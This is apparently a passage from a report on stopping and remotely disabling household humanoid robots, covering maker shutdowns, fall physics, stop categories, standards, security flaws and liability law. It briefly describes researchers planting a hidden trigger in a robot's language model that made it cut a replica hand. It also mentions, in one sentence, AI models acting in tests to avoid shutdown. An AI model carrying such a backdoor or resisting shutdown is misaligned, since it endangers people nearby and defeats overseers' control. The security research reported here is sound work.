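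A draft national standard that officials completed in June would require a driverless car to handle a poor connection by itself rather than leave the problem to remote staff. A household robot needs the same ability. A power cut can disable every wireless router on a street, and a robot helping someone down the stairs at that moment has to finish without remote help.

### Jibo's slow decline

When a robot maker closes, its customers may lose the use of their robots for good, whereas the taxi passengers lost only a journey. Jibo was a foot-tall home robot with a round screen for a face. It danced, recognized people and played word games with children. Its developers raised $3.7 million from the public on Indiegogo, and *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019) puts their venture capital at $73 million.

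According to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, backers received their robots in September 2017, after long delays. The list price was $899, nearly $700 more than Amazon's Echo, a smart speaker that had reached the market during those delays. In November 2018 the company gave up its business registration, and an investment firm, SQN Venture Partners, bought its technology. In March 2019 the robots began to display a notice that their servers would soon close. A buyer who paid the list price in September 2017 had paid about $50 for each month before that notice.

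The robots had already begun to deteriorate by then. Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, which reproduces a Wired article, describes how SQN kept the servers running but stopped providing updates and repairs, and the servers began to malfunction. The company's last email to the article's author, in July 2018, advertised a discount. Its managers appeared not to have addressed owners directly about the situation for more than six months.

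A gradual failure is hard for owners to handle because they cannot tell whether their robot is broken or the service behind it is failing. They may waste time on repairs or miss the deadline for a refund. A gradual failure would also be dangerous in a robot that lifts things or people, because the robot would keep working after the manufacturer had stopped correcting faults.

Some owners grieved for their robots. Christal White of Texas had grown tired of Jibo interrupting her conference calls and was thinking of moving it to a spare room. But when she learned that the servers would shut down, her "heart broke," she says in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*.

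### Moxie and the software that outlived its maker

Moxie, a companion robot for children aged 5 to 10, had a more sudden end. Its manufacturer, Embodied, designed it especially for children who needed help with social and emotional skills. It told jokes, gave children "missions" and talked with them about their feelings. All of this required a constant connection to AI software on remote servers.

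Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced its closure in December 2024. The company said an investor had withdrawn at the last minute, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told owners that Moxie would not work once its online services ended, that warranties and repairs would stop, and that no staff would be available to help. It refused refunds, except perhaps for orders from the previous 30 days, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. A warranty offers little protection against this kind of loss because the company that issued it no longer exists.

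Parents also had to tell their children that Moxie would stop working. Unlike most products that stop working when a company fails, it had encouraged children to regard it as a friend. Embodied gave parents a letter to help, written as if from the "Global Robotics Lab". Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes a video in which an owner tells Moxie she loves it. The robot says it loves her too and asks whether she would like to share a memory before they say goodbye.

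In a letter reproduced by OSnews, Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, then announced that former members of the technical team were working on a replacement for the servers. The program, called OpenMoxie, would let owners run the robot's basic functions from their own computers. The team released it before the servers closed. But owners had to install a final update from Embodied before using it, and the company's servers would shut down by January 30, 2025, according to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that many owners missed the update.

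OpenMoxie shows that a small team can separate a household robot from its maker's servers within weeks, at least for basic functions. It mainly helped owners who heard about it in time and could set up a server at home. Parents who could not set one up had to find someone who could, or explain to their child why other families' robots still worked.

### Preparing for a manufacturer's closure

Six Degrees of Robotics argues that the industry should adopt standards for the end of a robot's life. Manufacturers would tell buyers from the start which functions depend on remote servers and which would work offline. They would also place what the robot needs in escrow with an independent party, which would release it if the company closed, so that owners would not have to rely on the goodwill of engineers who had just lost their jobs.

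An invented example gives an idea of what such a plan is worth. Suppose a household robot can last eight years but stops if its manufacturer closes, and there is a 10 percent chance of this happening at the start of each year:

- chance that the robot works for all eight years = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent
- average years of use = 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸ ≈ 5.1

The buyer pays for eight years of use but on average gets about five. If each year is worth the same, software that kept the robot fully working after a closure would be worth more than a third of the robot's price. Software that preserved only half of what the robot does, as a basic offline version might, would be worth almost a fifth.

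Escrow also creates a security problem, because anyone who obtained the key a manufacturer uses to update its robots could send commands to all of them, as with the shared key in the KARR car alarms. The independent party should therefore release software that lets owners control their own robots locally, but not the key to the whole fleet. The manufacturer could build this software before the first sale and have someone outside the company test it with the servers disconnected.

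## Stopping a humanoid robot

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a remote disable cuts power to the motors, the robot can fall on someone nearby. The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan blocked traffic, but they were stable on their wheels.

### Why cutting power can cause a fall

Factories often stop dangerous machines by cutting their power. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible when the arm loses power. The arm may leave its planned path, but its base cannot tip over, and once stopped, the arm stays still without electricity or software.

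The engineering association IEEE (2025), whose study group examined standards for humanoids, warns that a humanoid may still be unsafe with every joint braked and the power off. Engineers have to assume that the locked pose is unstable and the robot could fall over.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". An ordinary machine's safe state is passive, so the machine stays safe through a power cut or a software crash. A humanoid that stops on its feet is safe only while its software, sensors, motors and battery keep working.

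A rough calculation shows how much harm a fall could do. An earlier version of Digit, a workplace humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, is 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 meters) tall and weighs 143 pounds (65 kilograms). Suppose it tips over stiffly, like a uniform pole, so that its center of mass starts at half its height:

- energy released = mass × gravity × height of center of mass = 65 × 9.8 × 0.875 ≈ 560 joules
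- speed of the head on landing = √(3 × gravity × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.75) ≈ 7.2 meters per second, or 16 miles per hour

A 20-kilogram sack of cement would have to drop almost 3 meters to release as much energy as the robot's fall. If the robot were holding a 35-pound load one meter above the floor, the load would add about 160 joules. Walking at one meter per second would add only about 30 joules. Lowering the robot before it loses power therefore reduces the energy of the fall more than slowing it down does. A robot might hit the floor less hard than a stiff pole, because its knees would fold and its joints would absorb some of the energy.

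### Three kinds of stop

The three stop categories that manufacturers use for robot arms have different effects on a humanoid, depending on what it is doing:

| Kind of stop | Standing | Walking | Carrying a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: cut power immediately | Collapses or topples | Falls, probably in the direction it was walking | Falls with the load or drops it |
| Category 1: stop under control, then cut power | Has to sit or lie down before the power goes | Finishes its step, then sits or lies down | Puts the load down first |
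| Category 2: stop under control, keep power on | Stands for as long as its software and battery last | Finishes its step, then stands | Stands holding the load |

A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, is the easiest way to keep a humanoid on its feet. But according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, companies may not use it to shut down a machine in a dangerous situation. An emergency stop has to remove the power, either immediately or after a controlled stop.

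Ding and colleagues ran into this problem with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid they used to pick up and move small cubes. When someone pressed the emergency stop or walked into the work area, the robot was supposed to stand still and keep balancing. They tentatively compared this to category 1, but could not classify it without checking how the robot stops internally and whether its power eventually goes off.

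Standing still is also only a short-term way to stop a robot, because balancing drains the battery and the robot will eventually fall. The battery in Agility's newest robot lasts 90 minutes. A theft lock or payment lock may last for weeks, so the robot has to sit or lie down, clear of any doorway, before the lock takes full effect.

### Stopping in the middle of a step

Stopping a walking humanoid robot too abruptly can make it fall, and engineers have worked on this problem for at least two decades. *Emergency stop algorithm for walking humanoid robots*, a 2005 conference paper, proposed calculating the stopping motion in real time, because an emergency can occur at any point in a step. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one with a foot in the air generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still.

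In the Siemens tests, the G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Including the time to detect the person and send the signal, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. The international standard for placing safety sensors assumes people walk at 1.6 meters per second, so someone walking toward the robot would cover about 1.8 meters before it stopped. The robot may also be walking toward them. A factory can put its sensors far enough away to allow for this, but a kitchen may not have the space.

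The engineers also interrupted the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 percent chance of completing all twelve without falling.

Safety engineers expect far stronger evidence for conventional machines. In a Siemens reference system, the switches that cut the power have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 79,000 years of continuous use. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software, and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware.

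Sun and colleagues approached the problem by asking from which positions a robot can stop safely. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a robot in state *x*, which includes its posture and movement, will reach a stable standing pose within a time limit. It must do so without falling, hitting something it shouldn't or bending a joint too far. The robot counts as stoppable if:

*V*(*x*) ≥ *α*

Here *α* is the confidence level the designers require. The researchers trained a neural network on many simulated stops to estimate *V*, then used it on a real G1. If the estimate falls below *α*, the robot starts its safe stop without waiting for anyone to press a button. A high *α* causes more unnecessary stops, while a low one leaves more situations in which the robot can no longer stop safely. The researchers limited the method to a known task and environment, so its estimates may not hold in a cluttered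 home.

According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), humanoid robots typically respond to an emergency stop with a fixed maneuver, without checking whether it can succeed. The paper proposes a system that estimates whether a safe stop is feasible and, if not, switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement. Damping may not keep the robot upright, but it can slow the fall.

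When a remote disable isn't urgent, waiting until the robot can stop safely can avoid most of the risk of a fall. Suppose a robot can stop safely during 95 percent of its working time. If a lender's command took effect immediately, about one robot in 20 would fall. Waiting for a safe moment might delay the lock by only a few seconds. In an emergency, it may be necessary to stop the robot immediately, despite the risk of a fall, to prevent something worse.

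### Standards for robots that balance

BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for the first ISO safety standard for balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the existing standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It will apply to balancing robots with legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It will not cover robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, or hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A second part will cover how companies install balancing robots for particular jobs.

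Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and commercial use. A revised version was in its final approval stage in June 2026. ISO's summary of the revision mentions physical contact between people and robots, but not balance. IEEE's study group found that the 2014 version calls for minimizing the risk of falling over but refers designers to wheelchair stability tests. These tests do not cover a machine that balances itself and changes its footing as it moves.

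A humanoid in the home might therefore not be fully covered by either standard, because the one written for balancing robots excludes homes and the existing one for homes contains little about balancing. ISO is also drafting common safety requirements for industrial and service robots, which could narrow this gap, but that project was still at the working-draft stage in April 2026.

The United States has a standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, which ANSI, the American standards institute, lists as reaffirmed in 2026. In its 2025 review, IEEE called R15.08-1 the only safety standard whose scope did not exclude balancing robots. But the standard's stability rules cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base, so a humanoid could satisfy them and still fall when it loses power.

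IEEE's study group concluded that standards still lack an agreed definition of stability, tests to measure it and thresholds for what is safe enough. It also doubts that failures per hour are the right measure. That measure works for a relay, which fails at a fairly predictable rate, but a humanoid can fall with every part working if the floor is slippery or someone bumps into it. The group therefore recommends measuring how often robots succeed at particular tasks, including carrying loads, recovering from pushes and falling in a controlled way. Nobody can test every combination of task, load and surroundings, so good results would not guarantee safety in a real home.

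One of the group's illustrative examples is a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. If a person entered the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and stay almost motionless. For the 1.75-meter Digit, the zone would be 3.5 meters across, wider than many bedrooms. This would not work for a robot that has to help someone out of bed.

Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, told Tech Briefs that mobile robots without arms can stay safe by stopping whenever someone comes too close, but that people want humanoids for their ability to touch and handle things. For humanoids to work in close contact with people, manufacturers will need to reduce the harm a fall can do. IEEE suggests soft surfaces, a low center of gravity and airbags.

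### How Agility changed Digit's stop

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller, but made the mistake of putting it outside the robot, so Digit fell if communication with the controller failed.

The company later put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot to intervene if the main control system makes a bad decision. Digit now comes to a controlled stop before its power goes off, including when it loses communication. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer meets performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades, and that the robot has an emergency stop button. Customers' staff can also intervene with a handheld control.

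If a household robot relied on a server or a separate box to decide how to stop, it could fall in the same way during a network failure.

Even with these changes, Agility kept its robots behind barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained that 150 robots could not each have a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It detects people and can move out of their way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

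Kneeling makes sense as a safety measure. If it halved the height of the robot's center of mass, a later fall would release about half as much energy. However, the robot has to detect the person and kneel in time, and a kneeling robot is a tripping hazard. Agility argues that companies should measure how well AI performs in safety functions, but *Built for the Real World* gives no figure for how often Digit fails to detect someone. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) cautions that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

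Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a safety pendant that lets a manager stop a robot instantly, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. A pendant suits a warehouse with trained staff on every shift. In a home, the only person present may be the one the robot is helping, who might not be able to reach the pendant after a fall.

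*Built for the Real World* covers safety stops but does not mention locks for theft, missed payments or the end of a service. It also does not explain what would happen to the robots if Agility closed. Customers have reason to ask, because the company had an operating loss of $140 million on revenue of $1.8 million in 2025. It does report about $300 million in multiyear orders. Its current customers are businesses that can negotiate these terms in a contract, but Agility eventually wants to sell robots for homes, where buyers will have less bargaining power.

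### Stops on four-legged robots

Four legs make a stationary robot more stable than two, but cutting its power can still be dangerous. The manual for RBQ, a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, warns that the emergency button in the app cuts power to all motors without locking the legs. On a slope, stairs or a slippery floor, the robot can then slide or roll.

The button on the back of the robot instead makes the joints resist movement, so the robot may settle to the ground, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*. Someone in a hurry could easily assume that both buttons do the same thing. Household robots should have one obvious emergency control that has the same effect whether the user presses it on the robot or in an app.

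Satyress, a California company, advertises its robot's stop functions. The robot, ThreeHalves, is a horned, centaur-like machine more than six feet tall, being developed for wildfires, disaster zones and toxic industrial sites. Satyress says brakes and pin locks immobilize the machine if a system fails. The company also publishes which parts a person could damage to stop it, and notes that an ordinary doorway would slow it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a repost of a Newsweek article.

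Locked joints can hold a four-legged machine steady, but a two-legged one might topple. The brakes and locks are therefore a better model for household humanoids if the robot sits down before they engage. Publishing how to stop a robot also helps firefighters and bystanders who have no account or password. But ThreeHalves is still in development, some people online suspect that it is an art project, and ChinaTechNews cites no independent test of the safeguards.

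IEEE's study group proposed five levels for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. These three companies' machines roughly match some of them:

| Level | What the robot does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power immediately | Rainbow Robotics' app button |
| 1 | Uses brakes or resistance to absorb its movement | Rainbow Robotics' rear button, Satyress's brakes |
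| 2 | Curls up to take less space, whatever is around it | None of the three |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | Digit 5, when it detects a person |
| 4 | Always moves so that a sudden failure would not endanger anyone | None of the three |

IEEE's levels only loosely match Digit 5's behavior, because they describe responses after something has gone wrong, while Digit 5 kneels when a person is nearby. Higher levels depend on more sensors and software. A robot that can no longer see its surroundings cannot carry out a level 3 stop, so it needs a simpler backup response.

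### Security flaws and hidden triggers

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1. The flaw could give someone within Bluetooth range full control of a robot, which could then compromise others nearby. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a security company, reported that a G1 sent data about itself to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the user.

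Like the flaw in KARR's car alarms, the Bluetooth flaw requires an intruder to be close to the first device. But unlike cars with KARR alarms, robots in a warehouse or care home might infect each other. The data reports can also expose what happens in a home, even if nobody misuses the robot's controls.

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Officials warned that foreign adversaries could collect data through networked robots or interfere with them remotely. Restricting imports does not remove flaws from robots made elsewhere; the American car companies' servers and alarms had flaws too.

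Someone could also make a robot dangerous by tampering with its AI model before the owner receives it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Binghamton University researchers used a language model to turn spoken requests into steps for a fruit-slicing robot. They had planted a hidden trigger in the model, and when it was active, the robot cut a replica of a human hand instead of the fruit.

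An owner who never used the trigger might see nothing wrong. The researchers also built a defense that uses a language model to look for such an attack before the robot acts, and they think it could catch one. Relying on this defense alone would be risky because it can make mistakes. An emergency stop lets a person intervene even if the defense misses the attack, but perhaps not in time to prevent the first cut. Limits on the robot's force, or on which tools it may use near people, could prevent some injuries that a stop button cannot.

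General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid, so the same model that plans a household robot's tasks might also control its movements. In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, which is another reason to keep the stop function outside the AI.

Stopping a humanoid is harder than stopping a robot arm. A separate switch can cut power to the motors whatever the AI does, but the robot needs working software to sit down safely first. If the power stays on to give it time to sit, faulty or compromised software could keep the robot moving instead.

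One solution is for a separate safety computer to order the robot to sit and then, after a fixed time, make the joints resist movement whether or not the robot has sat down. The robot might still fall, but compromised software could delay the stop only until that time ran out. An emergency button might allow one second, and a payment lock several minutes.

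## Law on robot shutdown and who pays when it goes wrong

A manufacturer can set how long a humanoid has to sit down before its motors lose power. If someone gets hurt during that time, a court may have to decide who pays. No court has yet ruled on the remote disabling of a household humanoid. A claim would depend on machine safety rules, cybersecurity duties and liability law, most of which legislators wrote with other products in mind.

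### China's nine planned standards

China is planning mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) invited comments from December 3 to 9 on plans for nine standards. These are proposals to write standards, so they do not bind anyone yet. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards would cover ethics, mechanical safety, electrical safety, cryptography, data recording, protection of sensitive personal information, charging equipment, electromagnetic interference and management of the whole robot.

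Neither Stan nor the state news agency Xinhua mentions an emergency stop or a remote stop in describing the nine standards. An emergency stop would fit in the mechanical safety standard, and the cryptography standard could cover how a robot checks that a command is genuine.

The ethics standard would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode. A robot could stop acting affectionately but keep doing the laundry or walking towards someone, so this control is not a shutdown. Manufacturers will need to make it look quite different from the emergency stop so that nobody presses the wrong one in a hurry.

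Each robot would also carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which Stan says would let authorities trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The identifier cannot disable a robot by itself, but it could support a blocklist of stolen robots like the one mobile operators use for phones. That blocklist would raise the same dispute over whose theft report is enough. The ministry had already proposed common coding rules for such identifiers in August, as part of a plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

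Separate ethics guidelines from the science ministry address stopping more directly, asking developers to provide for human intervention so that a robot's operations can be "suspended, adjusted or terminated when necessary", according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). But People's Daily describes the guidelines as a reference for researchers and research institutions, so they are not a binding product rule. As reported in the press, they don't specify who decides that a stop is necessary or whether that person has to be near the robot.

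Xinhua reports that the guidelines ask developers of robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory to specify which decisions need human confirmation. Li Tao of Nankai University told Science and Technology Daily that supervision requires a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, an employee who can send a stop command but cannot tell whether the robot is holding someone is not supervising it.

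*China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese report on the ethics of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world. The report treats an off switch mainly as a way to protect the user's freedom of choice. For physical safety, it relies on limiting what the machine can do.

### European rules on stopping and security

The European Union has binding rules, but they start at different times:

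| EU law | Start date | Main relevance to remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report attacks |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Injured people can claim for defective software |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Stop functions and remote supervision |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 11, 2027 | Secure design and updates |

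The Machinery Regulation's date was originally January 14, and the EU later corrected it.

Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". These demands can conflict for a humanoid, because cutting the power stops it fastest but can make it fall. The regulation exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A humanoid manufacturer would struggle to use this exemption, because a controlled stop that leaves the robot sitting down would usually reduce the risk.

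The regulation also comes close to requiring a remote stop. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do this only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly. A clerk disabling robots from a list of unpaid accounts would not meet this condition, although a manufacturer might argue that a payment lock is a separate function. Meeting the condition in a home would probably mean letting a stranger watch through a camera.

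It is uncertain how much of this applies to household robots. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum with a wireless connection clearly fits that description. A humanoid that lifts people, or that the manufacturer also sells to factories, is harder to classify, and no court has ruled on the question.

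The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, so it should apply to household robots. From December 2027, manufacturers must protect their products against unauthorized access and normally supply security updates for at least five years. A manufacturer that is closing and can no longer meet its duties must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. This rule would give owners of a robot like Moxie notice, but it does not require the company to keep the robot working.

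Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market, but it would not have applied to most of the car flaws that researchers found, because nobody was known to be exploiting them. The duty to repair flaws without delay, which starts in December 2027, is more useful in cases like the KARR alarm, where the fix took 18 months.

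### European liability for defective robots

The new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive treats software as a product and also covers a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as a server that controls whether a robot can run.

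A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product through updates. A missing security update can count as a defect. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same even if someone else, such as an intruder, contributed to the harm.

Robot owners may find it hard to prove what happened inside a machine they cannot inspect. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on records of stop commands.

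The directive covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or the loss of its use. Someone whose robot stops working for a month without hurting anyone has to rely on the contract or on consumer law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, which excludes a care agency that loses the use of 50 robots.

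### The United States

No federal statute specifically requires a household robot to have an emergency stop or a remote stop. But under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall.

Injured people rely mostly on state product liability law. They can argue that the manufacturer made a particular robot badly, chose an unsafe design or gave inadequate warnings. In many states, anyone challenging the design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A robot that puts down its load before locking would be an obvious alternative to one that freezes. State law often prevents people from suing in tort for purely financial losses, so an owner who loses only the use of a robot usually needs a contract or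 consumer protection claim.

The USASF judgment shows that wrongly disabling a financed product can be an unfair practice. In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission investigated a different kind of shutdown, after Nest, a smart-home company, ended the service behind its Revolv home-control hubs. FTC staff were concerned that this would cause substantial injury that buyers could not avoid, but they closed the investigation partly because Nest had sold few hubs and offered refunds. It is unclear how the agency would treat a manufacturer that disabled thousands of robots and refused refunds.

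American lawmakers have paid more attention to where robots come from. The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese-made ground robots, including humanoids. The bill, like the Trump administration's July restrictions, is meant to prevent control from abroad by keeping out certain manufacturers.

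In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Although it was not about robots, a robot law could also require companies to consider what a shutdown would interrupt.

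### A robot wrongly disabled while assisting someone

In an invented case, a man buys a humanoid robot on credit to help his mother, who lives with him. He has made every payment, but the lender's records are wrong and the lender sends a lock command. The robot stops while helping the mother out of a chair, and she falls and breaks a hip.

The mother's best claim in Europe is probably against the manufacturer. She can argue that people are entitled to expect that a payment lock will not disable a robot while it is supporting someone. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the lender, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the lender afterwards. If a separate software company supplied the lock, that company may also be liable for a defective component.

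The lender sent the shutdown order but did not make the robot, so a claim against the lender would normally depend on the country's negligence or contract law. In the United States, the borrower's mother could sue the lender for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective design. Her son, the borrower, could claim for breach of contract, and regulators could treat the shutdown as an unfair practice. His loan agreement may require arbitration, but his mother did not sign it and may still be able to go to court.

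How the law divides responsibility matters if the lender goes bankrupt, as USASF did. Suppose the mother's losses are $80,000 and a court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the lender and 40 percent to the manufacturer:

- in a state where each company pays only its own share, she collects 0.4 × 80,000 = $32,000 from the manufacturer and perhaps nothing from the lender
- in a state where either company can owe the whole amount, she can collect $80,000 from the manufacturer

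The European directive would likewise let her claim her full covered losses from the manufacturer. If a care agency ran the robot, it might also owe her compensation for relying on a machine that a lender could disable during a lift. The son would probably owe nothing unless he had ignored a clear warning not to use the robot. No court has decided whether a payment lock that can take effect mid-task makes a robot defective.

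If the mother had been safely in her chair, the European directive would give her son no compensation for a week without the robot. India's hourly compensation rule is designed for this kind of loss, but it covers only phones, tablets and laptops.

### A robot that could not be stopped

Suppose a care agency's robot is carrying a heavy box towards a visitor. An employee presses the emergency stop on a handheld control, but the signal does not reach the robot, and the robot knocks the visitor over.

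If the Machinery Regulation applies and the stop did not meet its requirements, a European court would presume that the robot was defective. The manufacturer could try to show otherwise. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, a defense the directive generally allows. This defense would be difficult if the cause was a lost signal, since engineers have long known that wireless links drop out.

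The agency might be liable for negligence if it skipped maintenance, left the control uncharged or ignored an update. An owner who used the robot at home could face a similar claim. A lender that only financed the purchase would probably owe the visitor nothing.

The case is harder if the robot had a working button on its body but no remote stop. An American plaintiff could argue that a remote stop was a reasonable alternative design. The manufacturer would reply that no law required one and that it would have created a security risk. Hyundai and Kia made a similar choice when they left out immobilizers that American law did not require, and appeals courts have let negligence claims against them continue. But immobilizers were supported by decades of evidence and had no remote access that an intruder could misuse. No court has decided whether leaving a remote stop out of a household robot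 is a design defect.

### A fleet disabled by an intruder

In a third invented case, an intruder breaks into a manufacturer's server and disables 10,000 household robots in Europe for two days. Twelve people fall and suffer losses averaging €30,000. Every owner also loses two days of help, which would cost €40 a day to replace:

- injuries: 12 × 30,000 = €360,000
- lost use: 10,000 × 2 × 40 = €800,000

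If poor security made the robots defective, the directive would cover the €360,000, which is less than a third of the total. The intruder's part in the attack would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Owners could seek the rest under their contracts or national consumer law, but few people will sue over €80. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer would have to report the attack. Once the main duties apply, it could also be fined for inadequate security, up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine would go to the state rather than the owners.

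The intruder would be liable too, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue the intruder. The act does not allow claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software, so victims would have to sue the manufacturer under other laws.

American owners whose robots were vulnerable but never attacked would probably have the weakest claims. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Jeep owners who said they had paid too much for cars with a security flaw. Researchers had shown that they could take control of a Jeep remotely, but nobody had hacked one of the cars outside a controlled test. The court held that the owners had not produced enough evidence of an injury to sue. Owners whose robots had been disabled by an intruder would find it much easier to prove an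 injury.

A lender would probably owe nothing unless the intruder had entered through the lender's systems. If the intruder had used an employee's shared password, as at Texas Auto Center, the main question would be whether the lender was negligent. A care agency might also be liable to its clients if it had no plan for a day without robots. No court has decided how to divide the losses when an intruder disables thousands of robots that people rely on for physical help.

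### Should the law require a remote stop?

Supporters of a mandatory remote stop can cite cases where nobody can reach the robot. A person who has fallen may be alone with a robot that is blocking the door or still trying to lift them. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault may need to stop thousands of robots before owners read a recall notice. If the function is voluntary, some companies may leave it out to save money, as Hyundai and Kia did with immobilizers.

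Opponents argue that the law would require every manufacturer to build in access that an intruder wants. A lender, an abusive partner or a government might also use that access for purposes the legislature never intended. The remote stop may also fail when someone needs it most, because the robot is out of network coverage or its software has crashed.

A simple comparison shows what the argument depends on. Let *r* be the yearly chance that a robot needs a remote stop when no local one will do, and *h* the harm that the stop prevents. Let *w* be the yearly chance of an ordinary wrongful stop, *q* the yearly chance that an intruder stops the whole fleet, and *c* the average harm from each unwanted stop. Ignoring the cost of building it, a remote stop does more good than harm if:

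*r* × *h* > (*w* + *q*) × *c*

Suppose one robot in 10,000 needs such a stop each year, and each stop prevents €50,000 of harm. The yearly benefit is then €5 per robot. If *w* is 0.1 percent, *q* is 0.5 percent and an unwanted stop does €500 of harm on average, the expected harm is €3 per robot. If some unwanted stops make robots drop people, and this doubles the average harm to €1,000, the expected harm rises to €6 and the remote stop is no longer worthwhile. The formula leaves out the shortage of replacement help after a fleet-wide attack.

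These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for household humanoids. Until someone does, the case for requiring a safe local stop is much stronger than the case for requiring a remote one. A local stop helps in many of the same emergencies, and an intruder cannot trigger it remotely.

A law could also require an automatic stop without giving anyone remote access. In 2021 Congress ordered regulators to write a rule requiring new cars to have technology that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The statute does not require the car to accept commands from outside, though critics called it a kill switch. The regulators missed their November 2024 deadline. A household robot could similarly sit down by itself when it detects a fault, though a false alarm could leave its owner without help.

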